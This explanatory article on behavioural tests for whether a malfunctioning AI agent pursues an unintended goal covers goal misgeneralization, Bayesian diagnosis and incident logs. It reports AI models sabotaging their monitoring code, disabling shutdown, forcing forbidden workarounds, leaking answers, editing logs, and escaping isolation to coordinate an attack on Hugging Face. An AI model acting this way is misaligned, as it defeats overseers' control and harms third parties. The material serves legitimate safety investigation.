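# Behavioral Tests for Coherent Goal Pursuit in a Malfunctioning AI System

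## What it means for a malfunctioning AI to pursue a goal

Behavioral tests for goal pursuit examine what an AI system does to work out whether its harmful behavior is directed at some outcome. Engineers use them when a system in everyday use has started to do damage and nobody yet knows why. The system may be broken, so that it no longer does anything competently. It may be confused, acting on a false belief or an ambiguous instruction, in which case the harm stops once someone corrects the belief or clarifies the instruction. Or it may be competently pursuing an unintended goal, an outcome that its developers and operators did not want. "Malfunction" covers all three cases because it means harmful or wrong behavior from any cause, whether or not a goal lies behind it.

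Investigators run these tests by changing what a system receives or what it can do, then observing its behavior. They do not need to interpret the numerical weights inside the network. Most of the systems tested are agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions through tools (running code, sending messages, placing orders) instead of giving one answer. An agent's transcript is the stored record of its inputs, reasoning text, actions and tool results. The reasoning text, which the model writes before it acts, is called its chain of thought.

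### Why the repair depends on the diagnosis

Suppose an AI company catches its model deleting the code that monitors the model's own actions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such incidents, opens with this case and gives two readings of it. The model may have been confused, for example because it was trying to make the software faster and thought the monitoring code was slowing it down. In that case, the company only needs a simple filter that recognizes destructive commands by their text and holds them until a user approves. But if the model was deliberately removing oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive measures.

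A company that treats a confused model as a saboteur will spend money on heavy controls it does not need. Treating a saboteur as merely confused is probably worse, because a filter will seem to fix the problem for a while and people will stop investigating.

Model forensics is the essay's term for investigating why a model took a harmful action. *Why did my model do that?*, an earlier post by Aditya and Gerson from the same project, considers a coding agent that plants a bug in its own monitoring code. Language models often do weird things, they write, so even an act this incriminating doesn't prove that the model is scheming, and a scheming model needs a different fix from a confused one. The group's research paper, *Model Incrimination*, describes a two-step procedure. Investigators read the chain of thought for hypotheses about the cause, then test them by changing the environment and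 seeing whether the behavior changes as predicted.

Confusion can plausibly explain alarming behavior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviors for which closer study found a more benign explanation. In one, models solving math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The models were treating the math problems and the shutdown instruction as competing orders, and the behavior, which had looked like self-preservation, disappeared once the instructions said which came first. The ten cases were chosen to make a point, so they show that an alarming interpretation can be wrong, but not how often it is.

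The essay distinguishes misalignment, where the system knew that an action went against the user's intent and proceeded anyway, from a mistake, where it caused harm without realizing. An unintended goal is a broader notion, because a system can steer very capably toward the wrong outcome without understanding what its developers wanted. A simple filter may still fail against such a system. The standard example comes from a video game.

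### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents perform on levels they were not trained on. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used this game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to show that an agent can keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that strengthens behavior that earns reward. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin moved to a random reachable spot. The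 agents still ran and jumped past the obstacles to the end of the level, and they generally ignored the coin.

The reward was correct in every level, giving 10 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else. But as long as the coin was always at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so training could not separate them. Moving the coin was a distribution shift, a change that makes a system's inputs differ from those it was trained on. The result was goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills under the shift but uses them for an outcome other than the intended one.

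To test whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the part of the same network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The two components had learned different stand-ins for the coin, which is a reason for caution about attributing a single goal to a network, even when its behavior looks single-minded.

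The success rate by itself hides all this. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, reran the experiment in the course of promoting a proprietary remedy, and their figures for the ordinary agent are useful whatever one thinks of the remedy. With the coin moved, the agent collected it in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. That could pass for a mediocre coin collector. But a crude policy that picked at random among rightward moves collected it in 55.50% of levels, simply because a character moving right often bumps into the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the small remaining difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it. (Their scoring differs from that of Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of results do not line up number for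 number.)

Varied training helps a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. But this is a remedy for developers, and it requires knowing beforehand which feature of the training levels might mislead the agent.

### What licenses the word "goal"

A system, such as a game-playing network, pursues a goal when its behavior is best predicted by assuming that it selects actions because they bring about a particular outcome. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) states that its definition requires no internal representation of a goal and no "desire" to pursue it. The paper draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of describing a thing in terms of beliefs and aims when doing so predicts its behavior well.

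A standard objection is that every behavior fits some goal. A stopped clock could be said to aim at ten past four. The reply is that a goal explanation has to compete, and Langosco and colleagues write the competition down as a formula. Take a path that the system followed. One can explain it as the work of an "agent" that pursues some reward R, or of a "device" that follows some fixed rule d, and compute how probable the path is on each account:

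P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | R) × P(R), summed over the candidate rewards

P(path | device) = Σ P(path | d) × P(d), summed over the candidate rules

P(R) and P(d) are the weights given to each reward and each rule, respectively, before anyone sees the path. Under this definition, a system shows goal misgeneralization when it earns little of the intended reward in the new setting and the agent sum is, on average, larger than the device sum. The stopped clock does not meet the definition because a very simple rule predicts its behavior.

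Langosco and colleagues tried the formula in a small grid world. The probability of "agent" was 0.9999 for paths that went directly to where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they happened on the old route. They had constructed the paths to be clear examples of each type, so the result checks the definition but is little evidence that the formula can detect agents in less clear cases. They also concede that useful starting weights are hard to find and that the sums become impossible to compute in large environments. This rules out calculating them for a logistics agent, so investigators have to approximate the comparison by experiment, creating situations where the goal account and the mechanical account predict different behavior.

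Shah and colleagues demonstrate that difference with an agent that other researchers had trained to visit colored spheres in a hidden order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully around obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. Only the second change exposed an unintended goal. It also did more damage, because an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while following the wrong bot led to a heavily negative score. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that an incompetent system risks causing accidents,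 while one that competently pursues a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a certain shape and color, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 test environments. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, although nothing in the training had required such orderly preferences. Preferences from a first stage of training also survived a second stage with a different target, so operators cannot infer what a system now pursues from its most recent training target. Whether these findings carry over from small agents in mazes to large language models is an open question.

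The closest experiment to CoinRun with language models gave messier results. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice math questions whose correct answer was always option A, then shuffled the answers on 135 test questions. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.31, and its rate of choosing A rose from 0.26 to 0.94. Some models worked out the right number in their chain of thought but still chose A. For Qwen2.5-3B, an AI judge found this in about 66% of answers, but a mechanical check of the final number found it in only 19%. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut.

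This result is a warning that the chain of thought may omit some of what drives the action. It also shows that the boundaries of goal misgeneralization can be unclear. Mishra and colleagues count their result as an example, but a model can "always choose A" without adjusting its actions to reach an outcome, so it seems more like a system following a fixed rule. Describing the CoinRun agent as having a goal is much more useful, because it had to find its way through levels it had never seen.

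### Why a crisis is the hard case

In ordinary times a faulty system is easy to notice, because its inputs look the way they always have and the systems around it still work. A war or an epidemic removes both comparisons, because inputs change for many systems at once and the output of one failing system becomes the input of the next. What counts as correct behavior also changes, so sending ten times the usual number of masks to one city might be a disaster or exactly right.

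The same change in conditions can cause an incompetent system to fail and reveal that another system has been pursuing the wrong goal. Both seemed to work before the change, so to an operator both look like sudden failures.

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme version in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Society depends heavily on automated systems, some of which have come to seek influence and behave well only while that helps them gain it. A conflict, natural disaster or serious cyberattack then causes a few systems to malfunction. Their failures worsen the original shock, pushing more systems further from their training conditions until they fail too. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure and notes that its immediate consequences might be hard to distinguish from those of other breakdowns of complex systems. The essay offers no data, and Christiano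 says that any precise vision of catastrophe will be highly unlikely. A few agents like the one in CoinRun, running supply chains, would be enough to create the same diagnostic problem without seeking influence.

The return to normal is a distribution shift as well. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on short games in which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields made sense. In longer games, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and so collected fewer of the apples that earned reward. Similarly, an AI system could keep following an allocation policy that suited an emergency after the emergency has ended.

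### Three signatures and a running example

Three behaviors are evidence that a system is pursuing a goal. The first is persistence, where the system keeps working toward an outcome after that outcome becomes harder to reach. The second is consistency of aim, where it keeps working toward the same outcome when investigators change its inputs. The third is rerouting, where it tries another way to reach the same outcome when the first fails, as when the model in the monitoring case finds a command that the filter does not catch. None of these is conclusive alone, since a system stuck following a rule can also look persistent.

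An invented case makes the tests for these signs easier to compare. During an epidemic, a health ministry uses an agent to allocate medical supplies. The agent reads case counts, stock levels and delivery records, and orders shipments to regional warehouses. One week it starts sending far too much to warehouse X, while hospitals elsewhere run short. Unlike the other warehouses, warehouse X has software that logs goods as "delivered" when the truck sets out rather than when it arrives.

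The cause might be random error, with a different mistake on each run that happened to lead to X. It might be a stuck rule that sends surplus stock to X regardless of need. The agent might be using outdated data that still show an outbreak nearby. Or it might be pursuing a high recorded delivery rate, which is higher at X than at any warehouse where trucks can arrive late. Before the epidemic, recorded and real deliveries occurred together, just as the coin and the right-hand end of the level did.

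If the goal is the recorded rate, the next question is where that goal came from. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of failures in agents built on language models, separates goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, in which an agent optimizes an explicit metric against the spirit of the task. If the developers had rewarded the recorded rate, this would be specification gaming, and they would have to fix the metric. If they had rewarded real deliveries during training and the system still learned to pursue the recorded rate, it would be goal misgeneralization. The distinction matters for retraining, but much less to an operator who has to act this week.

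The repair the operator needs depends on the cause. A fresh data feed would fix stale data but would not stop an agent from pursuing the recorded rate. Barring shipments to X would stop a stuck rule that names X. It would also appear to stop an agent that pursues the recorded rate, until the agent found another warehouse with the same logging software.

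## Stating the rival explanations and what each predicts

An investigator who finds that the supply agent has flooded warehouse X can explain the shipments in several ways. Each explanation will fit the record, because the investigator read the record before thinking of it. The explanations differ only in what they predict about situations nobody has tried yet, such as the week after X closes. So it makes sense to write down the explanations and what each one predicts before changing anything. Otherwise a test can easily produce a result that fits every explanation.

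*If we had a misalignment warning shot* states that "behavior underdetermines motivation". Many motives could produce the same act, and some would not occur to a human observer. This is why the procedure in *Model Incrimination* collects hypotheses from the chain of thought before testing any of them. The chain of thought does not have to be accurate, because the tests should eliminate bad candidates. But the true explanation may never appear there, so investigators should add their own candidates.

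In one of the project's investigations, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model from Moonshot AI, to make a small improvement to a code library and commit the change (save it to the project's history). Old errors in the library blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model forced its change through with a workaround that broke its instructions, and its reasoning text often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. The model may have tended to avoid effort, or it may have mistakenly believed that it should leave the errors alone. If it was avoiding effort, fewer errors should lead to fewer workarounds, and the rate did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. The mistaken belief should have led the model to sometimes recommend leaving the errors when the researchers described the situation in the third person, but it never did.

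The researchers then tested whether the model knew that the developer would disapprove of the workaround. They expected a model that knew to try to hide what it had done, so they let it choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work. The model showed no greater preference for a narrow review in runs where it had used a workaround. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats this as only weak evidence that the model didn't know, since it might have recognized the test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to hide the workaround.

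More than one explanation can be true at once. Aditya and Gerson gave Kimi K2.5 a funding pitch to improve, along with a legal file showing that the company's main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model often added a warning to investors. Before running any tests, Aditya and Gerson listed five possible motives, including legal duty, protection of investors and ethical concern, plus one condition that might make the model more likely to act, which was that nobody was supervising the process. Removing the ethically troubling content cut the rate of warnings from 65% to 35%. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several factors together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had an effect only after they had removed other factors. An investigator who tests one factor at a time can therefore wrongly rule out a real cause.

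### Five explanations for the shipments to X

The first three explanations are random error, a stuck or faulty rule such as "send surplus stock to X", and confusion from old case counts that still show an outbreak near X. The fourth is that the agent is pursuing its assigned task by unacceptable means. Suppose the ministry told it to empty an overfull central store by Friday. Warehouse X accepts trucks at any hour, so sending everything there is the quickest way to finish. The agent has correct data, including reports of hospitals running short, and has no goal beyond what the ministry asked for. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic uses "recklessness" for "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task".

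The fifth explanation is that the agent has an unintended goal, here a high recorded delivery rate. An agent with this goal would keep favoring X after emptying the central store, whereas an agent trying only to meet Friday's deadline would have no further reason to.

In the first of three tests, investigators change the inputs to a copy of the agent so that they show X logging goods on arrival and another warehouse, Y, logging them on dispatch. In the second, the ministry closes X but leaves open a private depot that also logs goods on dispatch and that the agent has never used. In the third, the ministry replaces the old case counts with current ones.

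| Explanation | Inputs change: Y logs on dispatch and X does not | X closes | Current case counts replace old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Excess goes to different places on different runs | Excess scatters among the remaining sites | Scatter continues |
| Stuck rule that names X | Excess still goes to X | Agent keeps ordering shipments to X, and the orders fail | No change |
| Confusion about an outbreak near X | Excess still goes to X | Excess goes to sites near the supposed outbreak | Excess stops |
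| Assigned task by unacceptable means | Excess still goes to X | Excess goes to whichever site unloads fastest | Little change |
| Unintended goal of a high recorded rate | Excess moves to Y | Excess moves to the depot | No change |

No single test separates all five explanations. Changing the logging software distinguishes the unintended goal from the other explanations, and correcting the case counts does the same for confusion. Closing X looks like the most informative test, but if the depot is close to X and unloads trucks all night, three of the five explanations predict that shipments will move there. The investigator would learn more if the only remaining site that logged on dispatch were far from X and slow to unload.

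The table also gives only one version of each explanation. A faulty rule could be "send surplus stock to the site with the highest recorded delivery rate", which would match the bottom row in every column. To separate that rule from a goal, investigators need a situation in which following the rule no longer helps raise the recorded rate but other actions still could. For example, they could make every site log shipments on arrival and see whether the agent finds a new way to raise the rate, such as replacing slow long-distance shipments with quick local ones that no hospital needs. A system that only followed the rule would keep sending surplus stock to the top-ranked site.

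### Comparing an agent with a device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares, by calculation, two descriptions of a system: as a "device" that follows a rule and as an "agent" that pursues a goal. Any system can be described either way. For a thermostat, the rule "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". One part of the Go program AlphaGo is a network that chooses moves by reacting to the board, without looking ahead, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights.

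The calculation gives the two descriptions equal weight at the start and asks how well each predicts the path that the system took:

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

The two probabilities on the right are sums over candidate goals and candidate rules, like those in Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. Orseau and colleagues try the method on a triangle moving through a grid with four colored balloons, which are the candidate goals. For each goal, they allow every level of competence, from always taking a best step to never taking one. The candidate rules are tables that give the next move based on the previous move and whatever is directly in front of the triangle.

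The published results are logarithms, which convert to odds. The odds are more than 200 million to one that a triangle running in circles for 25 steps is a device, and about 940 to one that a triangle heading straight for a balloon is an agent. Another triangle takes 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the odds are nearly 100,000 to one that it is an agent. This inefficient path is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one because the balloon is hard to reach by accident, so clumsy movement does not rule out a goal.

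Two other results show how the choice of hypotheses can mislead. When the triangle moves at random for 100 steps, the method gives a 92% probability that it is a device, even though both descriptions predict the moves slightly worse than a fair four-sided die would. The device description ranks first only because random movement is not among the candidates, so the investigator's list needs random error as a separate hypothesis.

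In the other case, the triangle heads for one balloon, then changes course for a different one. The device description predicts this path better if the calculation allows only a single fixed goal, but the agent description predicts it much better if the goal can change. An investigator who assumes that a supply agent has the same priority all week could wrongly favor the device description for the same reason.

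*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between two categories with a score. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. To avoid requiring perfect competence, the method considers every level of success the system could have and takes the most random behavior that achieves each one, so the score is called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the paper's example, cheese appears to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on wanting cheese has an average log probability of -0.50, against -0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. In another experiment, the score for a known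 goal fell as the goal became easier to reach, because success at something easy is weaker evidence that the system was trying. The method requires running different policies in the same environment, so a record of past behavior is not enough.

### From a test result to a probability

A ministry in the middle of an epidemic will have to make the comparison with rough probabilities. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the investigator has narrowed the list to confusion and an unintended goal, and considers confusion nine times as likely. The prior odds of goal to confusion are then 1:9, which gives the goal a probability of 10%. The ministry closes X, and the excess shipments move to the depot that logs on dispatch. Before the closure, the investigator had estimated a 60% chance of this if the agent was pursuing the recorded rate. If the agent was confused, the chance was 15%, because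 the depot is one of several sites near the supposed outbreak. Dividing 60% by 15% gives a likelihood ratio of 4, and multiplying the prior odds by that ratio gives the new odds:

1:9 × 4 = 4:9

The probability of a goal is now 4/13, or 31%. The move to the depot was four times as likely under the goal explanation as under confusion, but confusion is still the more likely explanation.

Next, the investigator checks older orders and finds that shipments to X were largest just before each monthly delivery report. Suppose this pattern is twice as likely if the agent is pursuing the recorded rate as if it is confused. The odds become 8:9, a probability of about 47%.

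If the shipments had not moved to the depot, the ratio would have been 40 to 85, and the probability of a goal would have fallen from 10% to about 5%. A failed prediction should count more against an explanation that made the predicted result very likely. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* advises investigators to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, unless they have strong reason to think the test would have worked. That makes sense for tests like the one of whether Kimi K2 Thinking would narrow the review, because a model that knew it was misbehaving might not have tried to hide it. But if investigators followed this advice for every test, an accusation would be almost impossible to refute, so it is better to estimate the chance of a negative result beforehand.

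The ratios can be multiplied only if the second result adds something new. Suppose that, instead of looking through old orders, the ministry closes the depot as well, and the shipments move to a second depot with the same software. The goal explanation predicts this move, but if the two depots are next door to each other, a confused agent that chose the first would almost certainly choose the second too. The second result then has a ratio close to 1, and the odds stay near 4:9.

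Results that share a confound (a hidden factor that could have produced all of them) are weaker evidence for the same reason. Ten tests in an obviously artificial environment may all show how the system behaves when it recognizes a test. *Model Incrimination* uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence, since nobody can look up the true reason for a model's action. Aditya and Gerson likewise recommend combining methods whose errors are unlikely to be related.

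The example also leaves out three of the five explanations. If the depot unloads trucks quickly, an agent rushing to empty the central store might also have a 60% chance of using it. The move would then make both the fourth and fifth explanations more likely without helping to distinguish between them. The 47% figure holds only if the investigator has good reason to rule out everything except confusion and the recorded rate. The inputs are also usually judgments. With estimates of 50% and 25% instead of 60% and 15%, the first result would have raised the probability to 18% instead of 31%.

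### How sceptical to be at the start

Prior odds of 1:9 reflect suspicion of dramatic explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reviews ten alarming cases and supports this suspicion. In four, the model seems to have mistaken the situation for something else, such as an attack by a malicious user, a puzzle or an instruction to underperform. In two more, clearer instructions removed the behavior. Other explanations include bad judgment and a prompt that nudged the model toward drastic action. Together, these cases are a good reason to rank confusion high among the rival explanations.

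But the review uses cases picked for their benign explanations, so it cannot supply the 1:9 figure or any other. Investigators should also consider what they know about the particular system. If the supply agent's developers had rewarded recorded deliveries during training, an unintended goal would be much more likely.

The review also uses "benign" broadly. In one of the ten cases, a model took overly aggressive actions because it gave more weight to finishing the user's task than to avoiding risk. This case fits the fourth explanation, and the same behavior in a supply chain could kill people. A low prior probability of an unintended goal is therefore no reason to expect little harm.

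The pattern of confusion that disappears on correction has at least one serious counterexample. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a UK AI Security Institute report on a security incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that correcting the model's information did not reliably stop the harmful behavior.

The essay's second reason for scepticism is that sensational claims about AI have made future true cases less credible. This will affect how the public receives an accusation, but an investigator has no reason to think the accusation less likely to be true because others have exaggerated.

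*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) more broadly criticizes research that describes AI failures in human terms such as deception, scheming and self-preservation. It argues that many such studies do not test simpler explanations. The same behavior might come from following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, applying a trained habit such as "finish the task" or pursuing a genuine internal goal. The measurements can also be unreliable. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same model outputs with different automated judges and cutoffs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics, and 5.88% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. A rate of 6% after more sinister training may therefore be nothing unusual.

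Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim. A behavioral claim describes what a model does and how often. A functional claim describes the harm that follows in realistic use. A causal claim explains why the model does it, and requires experiments that change the suspected cause and test the alternatives. Saying that a model has goals or intent is a causal claim, although researchers often support it with only behavioral evidence. Observing the shipments to X supports only a behavioral claim. If changing the logging software changed the shipments, that would be evidence for a causal claim, even without access to the network's internals, because Gupta and colleagues accept stable pursuit of an objective under changed incentives as causal evidence.

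The main objection to such standards is that waiting for strong evidence can be disastrous. Opponents of regulation delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels by demanding more evidence. Gupta and colleagues reply that weak evidence can justify monitoring and other safeguards, as long as nobody presents it as conclusive. For the ministry, a 31% chance of an unintended goal may be ample reason to require human approval for large shipments, but it would not justify announcing that the agent has been gaming its delivery figures.

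### Can behavior identify a goal?

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring from a system's behavior what reward it is pursuing. Many different rewards fit the same behavior equally well, which is called the identifiability problem. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best course of action unchanged, and a reward that is the same for every outcome makes every action equally good. One can also always invent a reward for doing exactly what the system did. MacDermott and colleagues discuss ruling out this last kind of reward either by considering only goals about the state of the world, not the system's own actions, or by penalizing complicated goals.

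These remedies still leave several plausible goals for the supply agent. It could be pursuing the recorded delivery rate, the number of entries marked "delivered" or a favorable monthly report, and all three would lead it to send goods to X. The operator does not need to choose between them if they predict the same response to every measure the operator is considering. But those predictions may differ if conditions change, just as "get the coin" and "go right" predicted the same behavior until someone moved the coin. An unplanned event such as an epidemic can change a supply chain too.

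Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make the more radical claim that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Much of their argument concerns how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese or just food, and it is unclear whether a mouse that wanted cheese only with olives would count as wanting cheese. An observer has to choose a description before measuring anything, so Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the resulting score describes how well a system fits the observer's model, not a property of the system.

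Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a grid without any cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. Every mouse in this grid scores 0 on the measure devised by MacDermott and colleagues. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so all mice are tied. This seems harmless, since a test that cannot separate the mice should return a tie. Rajcic and Søgaard's example with two mice is a bigger problem for the measure. If each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. A mouse that walks away from the cheese might be bluffing or might have a poor sense of smell. Supply agents that compete for the same trucks would create the same difficulty.

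Orseau and colleagues already accept part of the conclusion, because they call their probability subjective and let it depend on the observer's background knowledge. Some observers' answers are still better than others. Even someone who began by thinking the circling triangle was a thousand times more likely to be an agent than a device would end up favoring a device by more than 200,000 to one. Observers do need to agree on the candidate goals and rules, and writing down the hypotheses lets others challenge them. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as one more tool, provided that researchers make the assumptions prominent and use the measures only in suitable settings.

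A third objection is that a language model may not have unified motives. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* concedes that a model might hold a belief at one point in a text and lack it at another. One part of the network might drive an action while another part represents the same action as bad. The assistant character that users talk to may also be a poor guide to what the underlying model will do. On this view, the question of what the supply agent "really wants" may have no single answer.

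In reply, the essay defines a motivation as a simple, easily described factor that helps explain behavior across different contexts. This definition doesn't assume a unified mind, and a proposed motivation can fail to meet it. If "it pursues a high recorded delivery rate" predicts what the supply agent does when X closes, when the logging software changes and when the ministry stops publishing its monthly report, then it is useful to call the rate the agent's goal. If each situation needs a different explanation, the investigator should stop talking about a goal. The 108 maze agents that Brown and Young trained mostly passed a similar test, while Kimi K2.5's warnings to investors had several causes, none of which explained all of the behavior.

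The reply is enough for an operator deciding what to restrict, provided that the contexts differ by more than the rewording of one prompt. But it does not show that anything inside the system represents the recorded rate. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilize information about their goals. MacDermott and colleagues think that studying a network's internals might eventually reveal which outcomes it pursues in a way that holds up under distribution shift, though they describe such methods as still at an early stage.

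## Preserving and reading the record of what the system did

When the ministry finds warehouse X overflowing with masks, it can stop the harm and preserve the evidence by withdrawing the supply agent's permission to place orders. Someone will probably want to restart the agent instead. A restart might also stop the shipments, but it can erase the notes, settings and messages that would explain them.

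In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to establish what goals the agents had pursued. About 95% of the agents ran on one research model, which the investigators could not question because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. Deactivating and encrypting the model was a reasonable way to contain it, given that it was dangerous, but this ruled out every test that requires running it again.

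### What to save before a reset

| What to save | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|
| Message history: instructions, operators' messages, reasoning text and actions, in order | Resampling, which means restarting the agent from a chosen point to see what it does across many runs |
| Snapshot of the file system, including notes and scripts the agent wrote | Restarting the agent with the same notes, or with one removed |
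| Tool results, exactly as the agent received them | Changing one input while everything else stays the same |
| Exact model version | Any test that runs the agent again |
| Sampling settings | Separating scatter between runs from consistent error |
| Requests to outside services, their replies and their state at the time | Simulating obstacles and closed routes |

Sampling settings control how random the model's choice of each word is. If investigators rerun the supply agent with less randomness than the ministry used, an agent that was making random errors may look consistent. The model version matters because a provider can replace the model without changing the product name, and the ministry would then be testing a different system from the one that filled X.

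Outside services are the hardest part to preserve, because nobody can bring back Tuesday's stock levels or the traffic on the road to X. Investigators can save the replies the agent received and build a stand-in that repeats them, but it works only for requests the agent made the first time. If the agent tries a private depot during a later test, there will be no saved reply, and an invented one might look odd enough for the agent to recognize a test. The ministry should also record the state of services that the agent could have used but didn't.

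All of these records must be stored where the agent cannot write to them. The agents in the Hugging Face case often edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect the investigation because OpenAI recorded the transcripts through a separate mechanism.

Public reports rarely contain enough information for this kind of work. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing incident reporting is not sufficient for understanding what goes wrong with agents. Reports tend to omit user prompts and the chain of thought, among other things.

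### Reading a log as a set of unplanned experiments

Every log of ordinary operation contains some unplanned experiments. When an order fails, a warehouse closes or an official objects, the agent has to respond, and the rival explanations often predict different responses. Investigators can mark each of these points in the log and record what the agent knew at the time, what changed and what the agent did next. They then code the response by noting which explanations predicted it.

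It is best to do this before reading the agent's reasoning at those points, because a fluent justification makes other explanations harder to see. Two people should code the log separately and include the times when the agent gave up or obeyed, since a list of only its workarounds would make any agent look persistent.

Here is an invented week from the supply agent's log. As before, the ministry has told it to empty the central store by Friday.

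| Event | What the agent did next | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the ordering system rejects 400 crates for X because the limit is 250 per order | Places two orders of 200 crates for X | Random error (weakly) |
| Tuesday: current case counts show that the outbreak near X is over | Opens the file, then sends X another 300 crates | Confusion about an outbreak near X |
| Wednesday: a road closure shuts X until evening | Holds 300 crates until X reopens, although warehouse Z is open and unloads quickly | Assigned task by unacceptable means |
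| Thursday: an official says to send X nothing unless X asks | Writes to X suggesting that it make a request, then ships 300 crates when the request arrives | Stuck rule that names X |

Monday's event is nearly worthless as evidence, because the agent had already chosen X, and even an agent that had chosen it by mistake would probably split the order and carry on. Tuesday's is much better, because the log shows that the agent opened the corrected figures. On Wednesday, an agent in a hurry to empty the store would have used Z, but an agent pursuing a high recorded delivery rate would have preferred to wait, because a truck to Z might have arrived late and crates still in the store do not lower the rate.

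Thursday's event looks like the strongest evidence that the agent was pursuing a goal, since a simple rule is unlikely to have led it to solicit a request. But the agent might have read the instruction as an invitation to check what X needed, so even this event makes goal pursuit more likely but doesn't prove it.

After this week, the two leading candidates for the agent's goal are the recorded rate and keeping X full. X logged goods on dispatch all week, so the record can't distinguish between them. To do that, the ministry would still have to change the logging software in a copy of the system. The log also shows only one response to each event. Investigators could use the saved messages, files and settings to restart the agent repeatedly from just before Wednesday's closure and see whether it waits for X every time.

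Even a careful reader can misjudge a system's intent from a log. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro was explicitly told to use only one tool but disobeyed when that tool was corrupted. This looked like deliberate deception, but the behavior disappeared when the instructions explained what to do if the tool failed. In another test, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at math, and it often put answers to the practice problems in the prompt. It stopped when the testing software made it note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, which suggests the original behavior came from poor judgment. Someone classifying the behavior from the original logs alone could easily have recorded both cases as knowing misconduct.

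### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They studied agents working on tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken that way, so many agents were unintentionally given an impossible task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

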